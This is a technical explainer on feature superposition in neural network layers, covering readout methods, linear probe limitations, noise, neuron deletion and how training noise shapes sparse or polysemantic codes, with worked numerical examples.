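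Prieto and colleagues found both kinds in a ReLU autoencoder trained on 12 features whose correlations formed a ring. With fewer than six neurons, the network arranged the features in the circular pattern that a linear autoencoder also learns. With six to ten neurons, it placed them in opposite pairs and relied on the ReLU. Six is the smallest number that allows one neuron per pair.

### Three features in a plane

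When three feature directions are 120 degrees apart and only one feature is active, with a positive value *t*, the readings are *t*, −*t*/2 and −*t*/2. A ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, which gives the correct value for all three features.

When two features are active with value 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The ReLU sets the negative reading to zero, which leaves the right two features at half their true values. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel and *h* = 0. This is the same vector as when none are active, so no readout can distinguish the two cases.

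More generally, adding the same amount to all three values leaves the activation vector unchanged. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this by assigning the directions to red, green and blue. Dark red (1/3, 0, 0) then has the same activation vector as salmon pink (1, 2/3, 2/3).

If no value is negative and at most two are above zero, only one list of values fits each activation vector. A readout can compute these values by subtracting the smallest of the three readings from all of them and multiplying the results by 2/3. For example, when two features have value 1 and the third has value 0, this turns the readings 0.5, 0.5 and −1 into 1, 1 and 0.

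This procedure is not linear, because the input determines which reading it subtracts. For the same code and the same two active features, a linear map returns distorted values, a threshold identifies the right features but not their values, and a search for the sparsest explanation recovers both the features and their values.

### One fixed linear map

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that linear representation and linear accessibility are different properties. Features are linearly represented if *h* = *Wf*, where *f* is the vector of feature values and *h* is the vector of activations. They are linearly accessible if one fixed set of readout vectors returns every feature's value to within *ε*, for every input with at most *k* active features and values between −1 and 1. Elhage and colleagues had argued that the first property leads to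 the second, because a neuron in the next layer can select any feature with a weighted sum.

A simple way to achieve this is to keep every overlap between two directions smaller than *ε*/*k*, so that *k* active features together add an error of less than *ε* to any reading. By the earlier argument about nearly orthogonal directions, 4*k*² ln(*d*)/*ε*² neurons are enough, which grows only logarithmically with the number of features *d*. With a million features and *ε* = 0.5, this is about 22,000 neurons if ten features are active and about 88,000 if twenty are.

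Garg and colleagues also prove that no other choice of directions and readout vectors does much better. For a fixed tolerance, the width must be at least of order

(*k*²/log *k*) log(*d*/*k*).

Shi and colleagues give the conditions as a tolerance below 1/2, at least two active features, a *k* that grows no faster than log *d*, and a sufficiently large *d*.

The proof uses the *d* × *d* table of all products *vᵢ*·*wⱼ*, which has rank at most *m*. Its diagonal entries, the gains, must be close to 1. By a theorem of Noga Alon, such a table must have a large off-diagonal entry if *m* is too small. The same is true of the part of the table covering any sufficiently large group of features, so every such group contains a pair with interference above *ε*/*k*. Turán's theorem, from graph theory, then implies that these pairs are common enough for some feature to have at least 2*k* interfering partners.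 At least *k* of the partners must shift its reading in the same direction. An input that activates exactly *k* of these produces an error above *ε*.

The bound concerns the products *vᵢ*·*wⱼ* between readout vectors and the directions of other features, so the directions themselves need not be nearly orthogonal. Garg and colleagues show this by adding the same long vector to every direction in a nearly orthogonal set, and a second long vector, nearly orthogonal to the first, to every readout vector. If both additions have length 3, the readout still works even though any two feature directions have a cosine of about 0.9 and each feature's direction has a cosine of only about 0.1 with its own readout vector. When all the vectors must have length 1, this freedom disappears as the tolerance shrinks, and each readout vector has to align with its feature.

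The square in *k*² comes from the worst case. If *k* overlaps of the typical size, 1/√*m*, all have the same sign, they add up to *k*/√*m*, and keeping this sum below *ε* takes *k*²/*ε*² neurons. Overlaps with random signs mostly cancel and add up to only about √*k*/√*m*, so keeping their sum below *ε* takes about *k*/*ε*² neurons.

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, turns this second estimate into a theorem. It fixes the set of active features first and then draws all the directions at random. Without noise,

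2*k* ln(2*d*/*δ*)/*ε*²

neurons keep every error below *ε* with probability at least 1 − *δ*. For a million features, ten active, *ε* = 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this is about 1,500 neurons instead of 22,000. The results are compatible because Garg and colleagues allow the active features to be the worst possible ones for the directions already in place.

Vompa checked the theory in simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 neurons. A Gaussian version of the estimate was close to the observed failure rate when failures were rare. But these simulations used random directions, and Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative.

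### A linear map with a threshold

A threshold can give the right yes-or-no answer even when interference distorts the value, as in the French, dog and question code. How many features can be active before the threshold gives wrong answers depends on the overlaps between them.

One of Ivanitskiy and colleagues' examples has 50 features in 25 neurons, arranged as an equiangular tight frame, so the overlap between any two features has size 1/7. If *k* features are active with value 1, the reading is at most *k*/7 for an absent feature and at least 1 − (*k* − 1)/7 for a present one. With three active features, these limits are 3/7 and 5/7, so a threshold of 4/7 always separates present from absent features. With four, both limits are 4/7, and no threshold works for some combinations. Yet in an example with six active features, a threshold of 6/7 picks out exactly those six because the overlaps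 have favourable signs.

For large frames of this type, a threshold can always read on the order of √*m* active features correctly. If the active features are random, this rises to order *m*/log *d*, as long as the directions cover the space almost evenly and have small overlaps. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove this for a bias that subtracts the average interference and places the cut-off halfway between the values for an absent and a present feature.

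Adding the threshold does not remove the near-quadratic requirement in the worst case. Garg and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order for yes-or-no features, and it also covers a ReLU with a bias. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it cannot reverse the order of the scores it receives. If its output separates inputs with a feature from inputs without it, the weighted sum must already have separated them. The ReLU's advantage in the French and dog example therefore lies in estimating values.

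### A search for the sparsest explanation

A linear map reads a feature's value using the same weights whichever other features are active. A sparse search instead infers which combination of features produced the whole activation vector *h*. When features outnumber neurons, many lists of feature values *f* satisfy *Wf* = *h*, and the search looks for the one with the fewest non-zero values.

In the code for French, dog and question, an English question produces the activation vector (0.71, 0.71), for which the fixed French readout gives the wrong value. A sparse search finds that this vector could come from either question alone or both French and dog at 0.71 each. It chooses question, which needs only one feature, and returns 0 for French. That would be wrong if the text were partly French and partly about a dog, so the search relies on the assumption that few features are active at once.

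Trying every combination is impractical in a large layer. Basis pursuit, a standard alternative, finds the list with the smallest total Σ|*fᵢ*| among those that satisfy *Wf* = *h*. In the example, the totals are 1 for the question and 1.41 for French and dog. With a suitable *W* and a width of order *k* log(*d*/*k*), basis pursuit can exactly recover every list with at most *k* non-zero values. This result comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements.

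The usual condition on *W* is the restricted isometry property. As Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, explain, *W* must approximately preserve the length of every list with at most 2*k* non-zero values:

(1 − *δ*)|*f*|² ≤ |*Wf*|² ≤ (1 + *δ*)|*f*|².

Two different lists with *k* non-zero values each differ in at most 2*k* places. If *δ* is below 1, *W* cannot map their difference to zero, so they cannot produce the same activation vector. Basis pursuit needs a stricter condition, and Vompa cites a proof that *δ* below √2 − 1 (about 0.41) is enough. Random directions satisfy this condition with high probability, but well-separated directions do not always satisfy it. For example, the three directions at 120 degrees are as far apart as possible, yet they add up to zero.

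Sparse search needs fewer neurons because it does not have to use the same weights for every possible combination of active features. Once it has identified the *k* active features, it solves *m* equations for their *k* values, and no interference remains. The main difficulty is identifying the active features. The logarithm of the number of ways to choose *k* features from *d* is roughly *k* log(*d*/*k*), and the required width grows at the same rate.

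Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare the formulas for how many neurons each method needs when 100 of a million features are active at once. The sparse search needs about 920 neurons and the fixed linear map about 20,000. A typical transformer layer has 4,096. They set the unknown constants in both formulas to 1, so the figures indicate only the scale of the difference.

| Readout | What it recovers | Width needed | Main conditions |
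|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed linear map, every input | Values to within *ε* | Between order (*k*²/log *k*) log(*d*/*k*) and order *k*² log *d* | Directions and readout vectors chosen together |
| Fixed linear map, typical input | Values to within *ε*, with high probability | Order *k* log *d* is enough | Random directions, active features chosen independently of them |
| Linear map with a threshold, every input | Which features are present | Nearly quadratic in *k* | Features are either 0 or 1 |
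| Sparse search, every input | Exact values | Order *k* log(*d*/*k*) is enough | Known directions, restricted isometry, no noise |

### What a poor probe score shows

Researchers often test for a feature by fitting a linear probe, which is a linear readout, to activations whose feature values they know. The probe can score low even when the feature is present. In the French and dog example, the best linear probe has an *R*² of only 0.5, although each feature can be read from the neuron almost perfectly. When *p* = 0.05, checking whether *h* exceeds 0.5 correctly determines the French feature's value in 99.75% of texts.

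The gap can be much larger when features are rare. Suppose that 10,000 features share 1,000 neurons evenly and that an average of one is active per input. Reading along a feature's own direction typically gives an error of about 0.03, so a threshold of 0.5 would almost always distinguish active features from inactive ones. But each feature has a variance of only about 0.0001, while the mean squared error is about 0.0009, which gives an *R*² of about −8. Shrinking every reading to a tenth of its size raises *R*² to 0.1, the highest average possible for a linear readout, but does not make the features easier to detect.

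A linear classifier can also miss a feature that another readout would find. Suppose a single neuron represents the feature "French" with the direction 1 and the feature "question" with the direction 2, and the two never occur together. The neuron's output is then 0, 1 or 2. No single threshold separates 1 from both 0 and 2, but checking whether the output is close to 1 identifies French.

Probes can also fail on new combinations of features, even if they are perfect on familiar ones. A probe for French fitted to texts without questions could learn the readout (1, 0) with a threshold of 0.5 and make no mistakes on those texts. It would then label every English question as French, because the question feature gives a reading of 0.71. Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe this as a general risk under superposition, because a boundary that is straight in the space of feature values can become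 curved after packing.

A network can use a feature that a linear probe misses only if its later layers can read it. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can perform a form of iterative sparse search, but it is unknown how far language models do so. Even if a researcher recovers the feature by sparse search, the next layer may be unable to perform the same search. Only a collision, in which inputs with and without the feature produce the same activation vector, rules out every readout.

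## What random perturbation does to each kind of code

Interference depends on which features are active, so the same input always produces the same interference. A random perturbation is independent of the active features. It can be Gaussian noise in the neurons' outputs, the deletion of a few neurons, or noise in the feature values before a layer combines them. The effect on localised, distributed and superposed codes depends on the type of perturbation.

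### Equal noise on every neuron

Spreading a feature over many neurons does not by itself protect it from random noise. If every neuron receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation *s*, a readout with vector *v* has a noise variance of *s*²|*v*|². Rotating the feature directions *wⱼ* and the readout vectors together can turn a localised code into a distributed one, but it changes neither the length of *v* nor any of the products *v*·*wⱼ*, so the signal, interference and noise stay the same. The formula for a linear readout's total error in Shi and colleagues' survey leads to the same conclusion, because equal noise on every neuron adds only *s*² times the sum of the readout vectors' squared lengths.

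When averaging over many neurons reduces noise, the improvement comes from a stronger total signal. If four neurons each output a feature's full value, averaging them cuts the noise variance to a quarter, but the feature's direction is then (1, 1, 1, 1), which has length 2. A single neuron that responded twice as strongly would match them. Spreading a direction of length 1 evenly over the four neurons gives (½, ½, ½, ½), and the readout along it has noise variance *s*², the same as when a single neuron carries the whole length-1 direction.

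Spreading a feature across neurons can still help if each neuron's output has a limit. If outputs must stay between -1 and 1, a feature with a value of 1 can have a direction of length 1 on one neuron or length 2 across four. This extra length is only available when few features are active at once, because several spread features could together push a neuron past its limit.

Rotation makes no difference only if the noise is also equal and independent across neurons. In the small layer with French at (1, 0) and dog at (0, 1), suppose the noise variance is 0.01 on the first neuron and 0.09 on the second. The French readout then has variance 0.01 and the dog readout 0.09, but after a 45-degree rotation both have 0.05. If the two neurons instead share one noise source of variance *s*², each readout of the localised code has variance *s*². In the rotated code, the French readout has variance 2*s*²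 and the dog readout has none, because the shared noise lies along the French direction. In both cases, rotation redistributes the noise variance between the features but leaves the total unchanged.

### Deleting neurons

Deletion acts on individual neurons, so rotation matters. Consider four features in four neurons. The localised code gives each feature its own neuron. The spread code uses a Hadamard matrix, a square matrix of 1s and −1s whose columns are at right angles. Halving its entries gives four directions of length 1:

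*w*₁ = (½, ½, ½, ½), *w*₂ = (½, −½, ½, −½), *w*₃ = (½, ½, −½, −½), *w*₄ = (½, −½, −½, ½).

Both codes can be read without error along the features' own directions. Suppose feature 1 is active with value 1, and we delete one neuron at random by setting its output to zero.

| Code | Deleted neuron | Probability | Reading of feature 1 | Other readings | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
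| Localised | The one for feature 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Localised | Any other | 3/4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread | Any | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 or −0.25 | 1/4 |

The total squared error over the four features averages 1/4 in both codes, and in every rotation of the localised code. For each deletion, this error equals the square of the deleted neuron's output, so its average over the neurons is |*h*|²/*m*, which rotation does not change.

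The two codes have the same mean squared error here, but the error is distributed differently. The localised code usually has no error but loses the feature entirely one time in four. The spread code always has a small error, but a threshold of 0.5 still gives the right answer for every feature.

The spread code's advantage grows with the number of neurons. Suppose 1,024 neurons carry 1,024 features, and 102 randomly chosen neurons are missing. In a localised code, each feature has about a 10% chance of being lost. In a Hadamard code, a single active feature has a reading of 0.90, and the readings of the absent features typically differ from zero by only 0.009. Each missing neuron removes an equal share of the active feature's signal, but the missing neurons' effects on any other feature's reading have mixed signs and mostly cancel. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) derives a similar rule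 for outputs that are sums over neurons, where random deletion causes smaller relative fluctuations when the effective number of contributing neurons is larger.

With several features active, the four-neuron code can lose this advantage. If features 1 and 2 both have value 1, the activation vector is *w*₁ + *w*₂ = (1, 0, 1, 0). Although each feature is spread over all four neurons, their sum occupies only two. Deleting a neuron now gives these readings:

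| Deleted neuron | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 or 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without neuron 3, all four features have the same reading, so no threshold can separate present features from absent ones. A more elaborate readout would not help either, because features 3 and 4 together produce (1, 0, −1, 0), which also becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) when neuron 3 is missing. The localised code loses one of its two active features half the time, but it never gives a positive reading for an absent feature.

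Heavier damage has a similar effect even when only one feature is active. If the distributed code loses two of its four neurons, the active feature reads 0.5. For half of the possible pairs of lost neurons, one absent feature also reads 0.5, and the activity of the surviving neurons does not show which of the two is active. The localised code also loses its active feature for half of the possible pairs.

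A spread code can recover completely from deletion if it has room to spare. Suppose that the four neurons carry only features 1 to 3. Every activation vector is then at right angles to the unused direction *w*₄, which means that

*h*₁ − *h*₂ − *h*₃ + *h*₄ = 0.

If neuron 1 is missing, later computation can replace its output with *h*₂ + *h*₃ − *h*₄ and recover all three features. The replacement contains the noise of three neurons, so its noise variance is 3*s*². A localised code with one unused neuron cannot recover a missing feature, because no other neuron carries any information about it. Recovery also requires adapting the computation to the particular neuron that is missing, and the fixed readouts in the tables above were not adapted in this way.

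Lower thresholds can provide tolerance without any such adaptation, but they produce more false positives. In Hinton and colleagues' model of word meanings, an element of meaning switches on only if every active middle neuron supports it, so a single missing connection can switch off a correct element. They suggest lowering the threshold to prevent this. In the earlier sparse case, requiring support from only nine of the 10 active neurons raises the chance of a false positive from about 1 in 40 million to about 1 in 800,000, though adding middle neurons can reduce it again. Hinton and colleagues also describe a scheme in which each middle neuron suppresses the elements that none of its words contain. A missing connection then does little harm if other neurons suppress the same element.

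### Noise on top of interference

Features in an orthogonal code don't interfere with each other, but under superposition they do, and noise adds to that interference. To see how the two combine, suppose a layer of 1,000 neurons represents 10,000 features along random directions of length 1. On each input, 20 features are active with value 1 and the rest are 0. Every neuron has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each feature is read out along its own direction, and a reading above 0.5 counts as a detection.

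The overlap of two random directions has a variance of 1/1,000, so the 20 active features contribute 20/1,000 = 0.02 to the variance of an absent feature's reading. Noise adds 0.1² = 0.01, for a total of 0.03. The standard deviation is therefore 0.173, and the threshold is 2.89 standard deviations above zero. A normally distributed reading exceeds the threshold with a probability of about 0.00195, so we expect about 19 false detections among the 9,980 absent features.

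| Code | Disturbance | Standard deviation of an absent feature's reading | False detections per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions, 1,000 neurons | Interference only | 0.141 | 2.0 |
| Random directions, 1,000 neurons | Interference and noise | 0.173 | 19 |
| Orthogonal directions, 10,000 neurons | Noise only | 0.100 | 0.003 |

The same noise causes about 17 additional false detections in the superposed code and almost none in the orthogonal one. The noise shifts each reading by the same typical amount in both codes, because all the readout vectors have length 1. But in the superposed code, interference has already moved the readings for some absent features close to the threshold. This makes the yes-or-no decisions less stable, even though the weighted sums behind them are as stable as in the orthogonal code.

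The layer also detects nearly all of its 20 active features, missing 0.03 per input on average. The test gives the right answer for any particular absent feature 99.8% of the time, but absent features so outnumber active ones that almost half of all detections are false.

The theory behind this calculation is older than the work on superposition in language models. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018), in *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, analysed networks that store a sequence of items by adding random vectors together. They define sensitivity as the gap between the average readings of a present and an absent item, divided by the standard deviation of the readings. If *z* is the sensitivity and *θ* the threshold, the probability that none of *D* absent items exceeds the threshold is

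Φ(*θz*)^*D*,

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The formula treats the readings as independent. In the example, the sensitivity is 1/0.173 = 5.8, and the chance of an input with no false detections at all is about 4 in a billion.

Raising the threshold reduces false detections but increases missed features. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts false detections from 19 to 2.7 per input and raises missed features from 0.03 to 0.19. At 0.7 there are 0.27 false detections and 0.78 missed features, which is close to the lowest total error. The example's threshold of 0.5 is therefore far from the best choice for this layer, though it would be a natural one if features were present half the time.

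The number of false detections also depends on sparsity and width. With 40 active features instead of 20, a threshold of 0.5 gives about 126 false detections. Doubling the width to 2,000 neurons while keeping 20 active features halves the interference variance and brings the number back to about 2, the same as in the original layer without noise. Further widening would eventually remove the interference but not the noise, because the noise in each reading does not depend on the number of neurons. If the same input passes through the layer many times with fresh noise, averaging the readings removes the noise but leaves the interference.

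Deleting neurons from this layer is much like making it narrower. If 100 of the 1,000 neurons are missing, the readings for active features fall to about 0.9. With the threshold lowered in proportion, to 0.45, there are about 31 false detections, compared with 19 in the intact layer. No feature disappears, because every feature's direction keeps most of its length, but all the readings become less precise.

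### The cost of cancelling interference

Interference would not use up the margin if the readout cancelled it. For two directions of length 1 with a cosine of *c*, the readout vector

*v* = (*w*₁ − *c* *w*₂)/(1 − *c*²)

gives feature 1 its full value and feature 2 a weight of zero. Its squared length is 1/(1 − *c*²), and the noise variance increases by that factor. At *c* = 0.9, the factor is 1/0.19, or about 5.3. The part of *w*₁ at right angles to *w*₂ is short, so the readout has to magnify it, along with any noise in the same direction.

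Engineers face the same choice in code-division multiple access, a radio technique in which several users transmit at once with different signatures, which correspond to feature directions. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) describes Lupas and Verdú's decorrelating detector, which removes all interference between users but amplifies noise. It also describes a receiver by Madhow and Honig that minimises the mean squared error, balancing the remaining interference against the noise.

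For two independent features with average 0 and variance 1, whose directions have a cosine of 0.9, the three approaches give the following mean squared errors for each feature:

| Noise variance per neuron | Reading along the feature's own direction | Cancelling the interference | Minimising the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 5.26 | 0.63 |

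Cancellation is nearly ideal when there is little noise, but with a lot of noise, its error is far larger than the error of 1 from always guessing 0. It gives a smaller error than reading along the feature's own direction as long as the noise variance is below 1 − *c*² = 0.19.

Cancelling interference can be a poor choice even when no two directions are close together. In a layer of 1,000 neurons with 900 random feature directions, a linear readout can cancel all the interference, but this increases the noise variance about tenfold because only about a tenth of each direction's squared length lies outside the space spanned by the other 899. With 20 active features and noise of 0.1 per neuron as before, exact cancellation gives a variance of 0.10, while reading along the feature's own direction gives 0.03, including interference.

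Cancelling only the active features raises the noise variance much less than applying a fixed linear map, which has to allow for features that are usually absent. In the same layer, removing the contributions of 19 other active features raises the variance by just 2%. A sparse search can do this if it has correctly identified the active features, even when features outnumber neurons.

Frady and colleagues found that the linear readout with the smallest mean squared error helps most when the number of stored values is at most roughly the number of neurons. Their networks could then store graded values at many bits per neuron, limited only by noise in the neurons. The simpler readout along each item's own vector left more interference but did not require inverting a large matrix.

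### Noise on the feature values

So far, the noise has entered after the features were packed into the layer. If an earlier computation estimates the feature values imprecisely, noise enters before the packing. The activation vector is then

*h* = *W*(*f* + *z*) + *ξ*,

where *z* is the noise on the feature values, with variance *s*₀² for each feature, and *ξ* is the noise on the neurons, with variance *s*².

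Every feature contributes to *z*, including the inactive ones. The squared lengths of *d* directions add up to *d*. If the *m* neurons share this total evenly, each neuron's noise variance is

*s*² + (*d*/*m*)*s*₀².

Packing ten times as many features as neurons multiplies the variance of the feature noise by ten. Arias-Castro and Eldar (2011), in *Noise Folding in Compressed Sensing*, call this effect noise folding. Noise on the neurons does not grow this way, because it enters only once per neuron.

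When the directions form a tight frame, the folded noise is equal and independent across neurons, so the layer behaves exactly like one with noiseless features and noisier neurons. Arias-Castro and Eldar prove that nearly the same holds for other sets of directions that cover the space almost evenly, after a linear transformation that equalises the noise. The transformation barely changes the overlaps between directions or the restricted isometry property that sparse search depends on. For restricted isometry, their theorem requires the coverage to deviate from perfect evenness by less than half in every direction. They estimate that large sets of random directions meet this condition when there are about 20 or more features per neuron.

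Noise can cause far more false detections when it is on the feature values than when it is on the neurons. In the layer with 10,000 features and 1,000 neurons, moving the noise of 0.1 from the neurons to the feature values raises its contribution to a reading's variance from 0.01 to 0.11. The feature's own noise contributes 0.01 of this, and the noise on all the other features contributes 0.10. Interference brings the total variance to 0.13, and a threshold of 0.5 then gives more than 800 false detections per input, compared with 19 when the noise is on the neurons. An orthogonal code with the same noise on its feature values would have almost none.

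*The Pros and Cons of Compressive Sensing for Wideband Signal Acquisition* (2011) reports that each doubling of the compression halves the signal-to-noise ratio, a loss of 3 dB. It also cites a result that, when the signal itself is noisy, identifying the active values exactly requires a number of measurements proportional to the signal's bandwidth. Bandwidth corresponds here to the number of features, so the very large reduction in measurements that sparse search allows in the noiseless case would disappear.

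Signals are often only approximately sparse, with a few large values and many small ones, and the small values together act like noise even when nothing is random. If the features counted as absent in the example had small values with a standard deviation of about 0.03, their combined effect would match that of the original noise of 0.1 on every neuron. Any calculation of how many features a layer can hold therefore depends on the assumption that inactive features are exactly zero.

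### Efficient detection and graceful degradation

Neuroscientists have used noise to argue for localised codes. In *Localist representation can improve efficiency for detection and counting* (2000), Barlow and Gardner-Medwin point out that most representations are localist for some properties and distributed for others. They argue that a localist representation of a feature allows very efficient detection in noisy data, and that distributed representations need more neurons to perform as well. They expect events that matter for behaviour to have localist representations because brains operate in noise. They accept that distributed representations are more versatile.

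Their conclusion is consistent with the result that rotation makes no difference under equal noise. A rotated code keeps its directions at right angles, which requires some neurons to have negative outputs. If neurons can only be on or off, two patterns that share an active neuron always overlap. Distributing the code then causes interference, so the comparison is between orthogonal and overlapping codes.

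Gardner-Medwin and Barlow (2001), in *The Limits of Counting Accuracy in Distributed Neural Representations*, studied how overlap affects counting. An animal or network that learns associations has to estimate how often events occur, and in a distributed code other events disturb the count. A correction can remove the average disturbance but not its variation from one sample to the next. They measured the resulting loss using statistical efficiency, the smallest possible variance of an estimate divided by its actual variance.

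The code with French at (1, 0) and question at (0.71, 0.71) illustrates the loss. Suppose a counter adds up the French readings of 1,000 texts. Each text is independently French with a probability of 5% and a question with a probability of 30%. The questions add about 212 to the total on average, which the counter can subtract. Sampling alone gives the number of French texts a variance of 47.5, and variation in the number of questions adds 105. The efficiency is therefore 47.5/152.5, or 31%, so the counter needs about 3.2 times as many texts to estimate the frequency of French equally well. Applying the earlier threshold of 0.85 to each text before counting would remove the problem in this small example.

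Gardner-Medwin and Barlow analysed two models of how synapses, the connections between neurons, might keep such counts. At 50% efficiency, the number of events a network could count at the same time was smaller than its number of cells in one model, and between 0.1 and 0.25 times its number of synapses in the other. Both limits are far below the number of events that the same cells could represent unambiguously. To count rare but important events efficiently, the network has to represent them with more active cells than common or unimportant events, which in the terms used here means longer feature directions. But distributed codes have the advantage that they can detect and count many events for which no neuron was set aside in advance.

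The argument for graceful degradation concerns lasting damage. Hinton and colleagues removed single neurons from their network, which they had trained on 20 words. They also added noise to every connection of the middle layer, which reduced accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. The network then improved much faster during retraining than it had from the same accuracy during its original training. When they left a few words out of the retraining, the error rate for those words also fell substantially, even though the pairings of words and meanings were random. Every connection helped to store many words, so correcting it for some words also removed noise that affected the others. A network with a separate neuron for each word would not show this recovery in the omitted words.

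A localised code can also be protected against deletion by copying each feature across several neurons. If four features have four neurons each, deleting one neuron lowers at most one feature's reading, to 0.75 of its original value, and leaves the others unchanged, however many features are active. This copying reduces capacity, because the same 16 neurons could have carried 16 features along orthogonal directions.

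## Training noise and neuron deletion in trained networks

The calculations so far started from given feature directions and then disturbed them. If the disturbance is present during training, the directions can adapt to it, and the kind of disturbance affects whether each feature ends up on a single neuron or spread over many.

### Sharing a neuron by accident

Polysemantic neurons can arise even when a layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) calls this incidental polysemanticity. Random starting weights can make one neuron respond slightly to two unrelated features, and training then strengthens both connections.

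*Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on the same work, studies this in the tied ReLU autoencoder from the earlier toy model, without biases. Each training input contains exactly one feature, with value 1, and there are at least as many neurons as features. The model also has an L1 penalty, which adds *λ* times the sum of the neurons' absolute outputs to the loss. An input with only feature *i* has the activation vector *wᵢ*, so the total loss is

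Σ (1 − |*wᵢ*|²)² + Σ ReLU(*wᵢ*·*wⱼ*)² + *λ* Σ |*wᵢₙ*|,

where *wᵢₙ* is the entry of *wᵢ* for neuron *n* and the second sum runs over *i* ≠ *j*. The penalty makes neurons matter individually. A direction of length 1 costs *λ* if it lies along one neuron and 2*λ* if it is spread evenly over four.

Ignoring interference and constant factors, a positive weight changes at the rate (1 − |*wᵢ*|²)*wᵢₙ* − *λ*, so only weights above *λ*/(1 − |*wᵢ*|²) grow. For example, if a direction has weights of 0.6 and 0.5 and *λ* is 0.2, the threshold is 0.51, so the larger weight grows and the smaller one shrinks. The threshold rises as the direction approaches length 1, until only one weight is left.

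In a layer of *m* neurons, two features have the same strongest neuron at the start of training with probability 1/*m*. If their weights on it have the same sign, the features interfere, and at least one of them loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the interference and both features can keep it. With *d* features, the expected number of shared neurons is therefore about *d*²/(4*m*). For 256 features, that is 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 and still 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experimental results over this range of widths were close to the formula.

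Adding neurons is an inefficient remedy, because the expected number of shared neurons falls below one only beyond 16,384 neurons. The report instead proposes duplicating a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to each copy's incoming weights and continuing to train. Each copy might then take over one of the features, although the report does not test this.

The experiment's main weakness is that no two features occur together. A commenter on the report predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features occurred independently. The earlier calculation for two features on one neuron partly supports this prediction, because sharing a neuron then has an expected loss of 2*p*², where *p* is the probability of each feature. But at *p* = 0.01 the loss is only 0.0002, which may be too small to overcome a penalty that holds unused weights at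 zero.

### Why the distribution of the noise matters

Lecomte and colleagues report that noise in the neurons can also cause incidental polysemanticity. When the hidden neurons are linear, as in this model, the effect depends on the noise distribution. Independent Gaussian noise with equal variance in every neuron affects a code and any rotation of that code equally, so it cannot by itself favour codes aligned with the neuron axes.

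Suppose instead that each neuron's noise is +*s* or −*s* with equal probability. A feature on one neuron then always has a reading error of size *s*. If the feature is spread evenly over four neurons, the error has size 0, *s* or 2*s*, with probabilities 3/8, 1/2 and 1/8. The variance is *s*² in both codes. But if the decoder subtracts *s* before its ReLU, an absent feature's reading is always zero in the localised code, while in the spread code noise makes it positive one time in 16.

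Rare, large shocks have the opposite effect. They reach a localised feature at full strength. A feature spread over four neurons receives them about four times as often but at half strength, so subtracting a smaller amount removes them.

Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, measures this difference. For a readout vector *v* of length 1, the excess kurtosis of the reading's noise equals the excess kurtosis of each neuron's noise multiplied by Σ *vₙ*⁴. This sum is 1 for a feature on a single neuron and 1/*r* for a feature spread evenly over *r* neurons. Gaussian noise has an excess kurtosis of 0, so spreading the feature has no effect. The two-valued noise has an excess kurtosis of −2, and noise with rare shocks has a positive value.

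### Sparse codes from Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise can favour particular neurons if the hidden neurons have a ReLU. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders to remove Gaussian noise added to images. The networks learned sparse codes, in which only a small share of neurons is active on each input, although the loss had no term explicitly rewarding sparsity.

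This is because a ReLU blocks noise when a neuron is well below its threshold. The table shows the effect on one neuron whose input noise has a standard deviation of 1.

| Input to the ReLU without noise | Average shift in output | Mean squared noise in output |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| −1 | 0.083 | 0.075 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.96 |

An active neuron passes on most of its noise, while a neuron two standard deviations below the threshold passes on almost none. Training therefore favours neurons that are firmly off for most inputs and well above the threshold when active. Neurons with similar incoming weights also pass on similar noise, which adds up in the output, so training favours neurons that respond to different things.

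The networks kept most neurons off by learning negative biases. *Zero-bias autoencoders and the benefits of co-adapting features* (2014) had already observed that regularised autoencoders tend to learn such biases. It argued that negative biases help training but harm the resulting code, because each neuron responds only to a small region of inputs and neurons cannot jointly describe a region with several dimensions. *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders learn Sparse Representation?* (2015) identified a bias in the hidden layer as a necessary condition for sparse behaviour.

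In their main experiments, Bricken and colleagues trained networks with 10,000 hidden neurons on CIFAR-10 images. More noise produced sparser codes, and the codes stayed sparse after the researchers gradually removed the noise. Laplace noise, which produces large values more often than Gaussian noise, also made the codes sparse. In small three-layer GPT-2 models, training with strong noise and then removing it reduced the share of active neurons from 17% to 6% in the first layer, from 18% to 2% in the second and from 30% to 13% in the third, with no significant loss in performance.

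The effect has exceptions. Networks with sigmoid or tanh neurons, which have no single "off" state, did not become sparse. In AlexNet, an older image classifier, the apparent sparsity came from neurons that never fired, and validation accuracy was about 62% instead of 82%. When Bricken and colleagues injected noise only deep inside a three-layer network, the earlier layers learned very large weights, which made the noise small by comparison.

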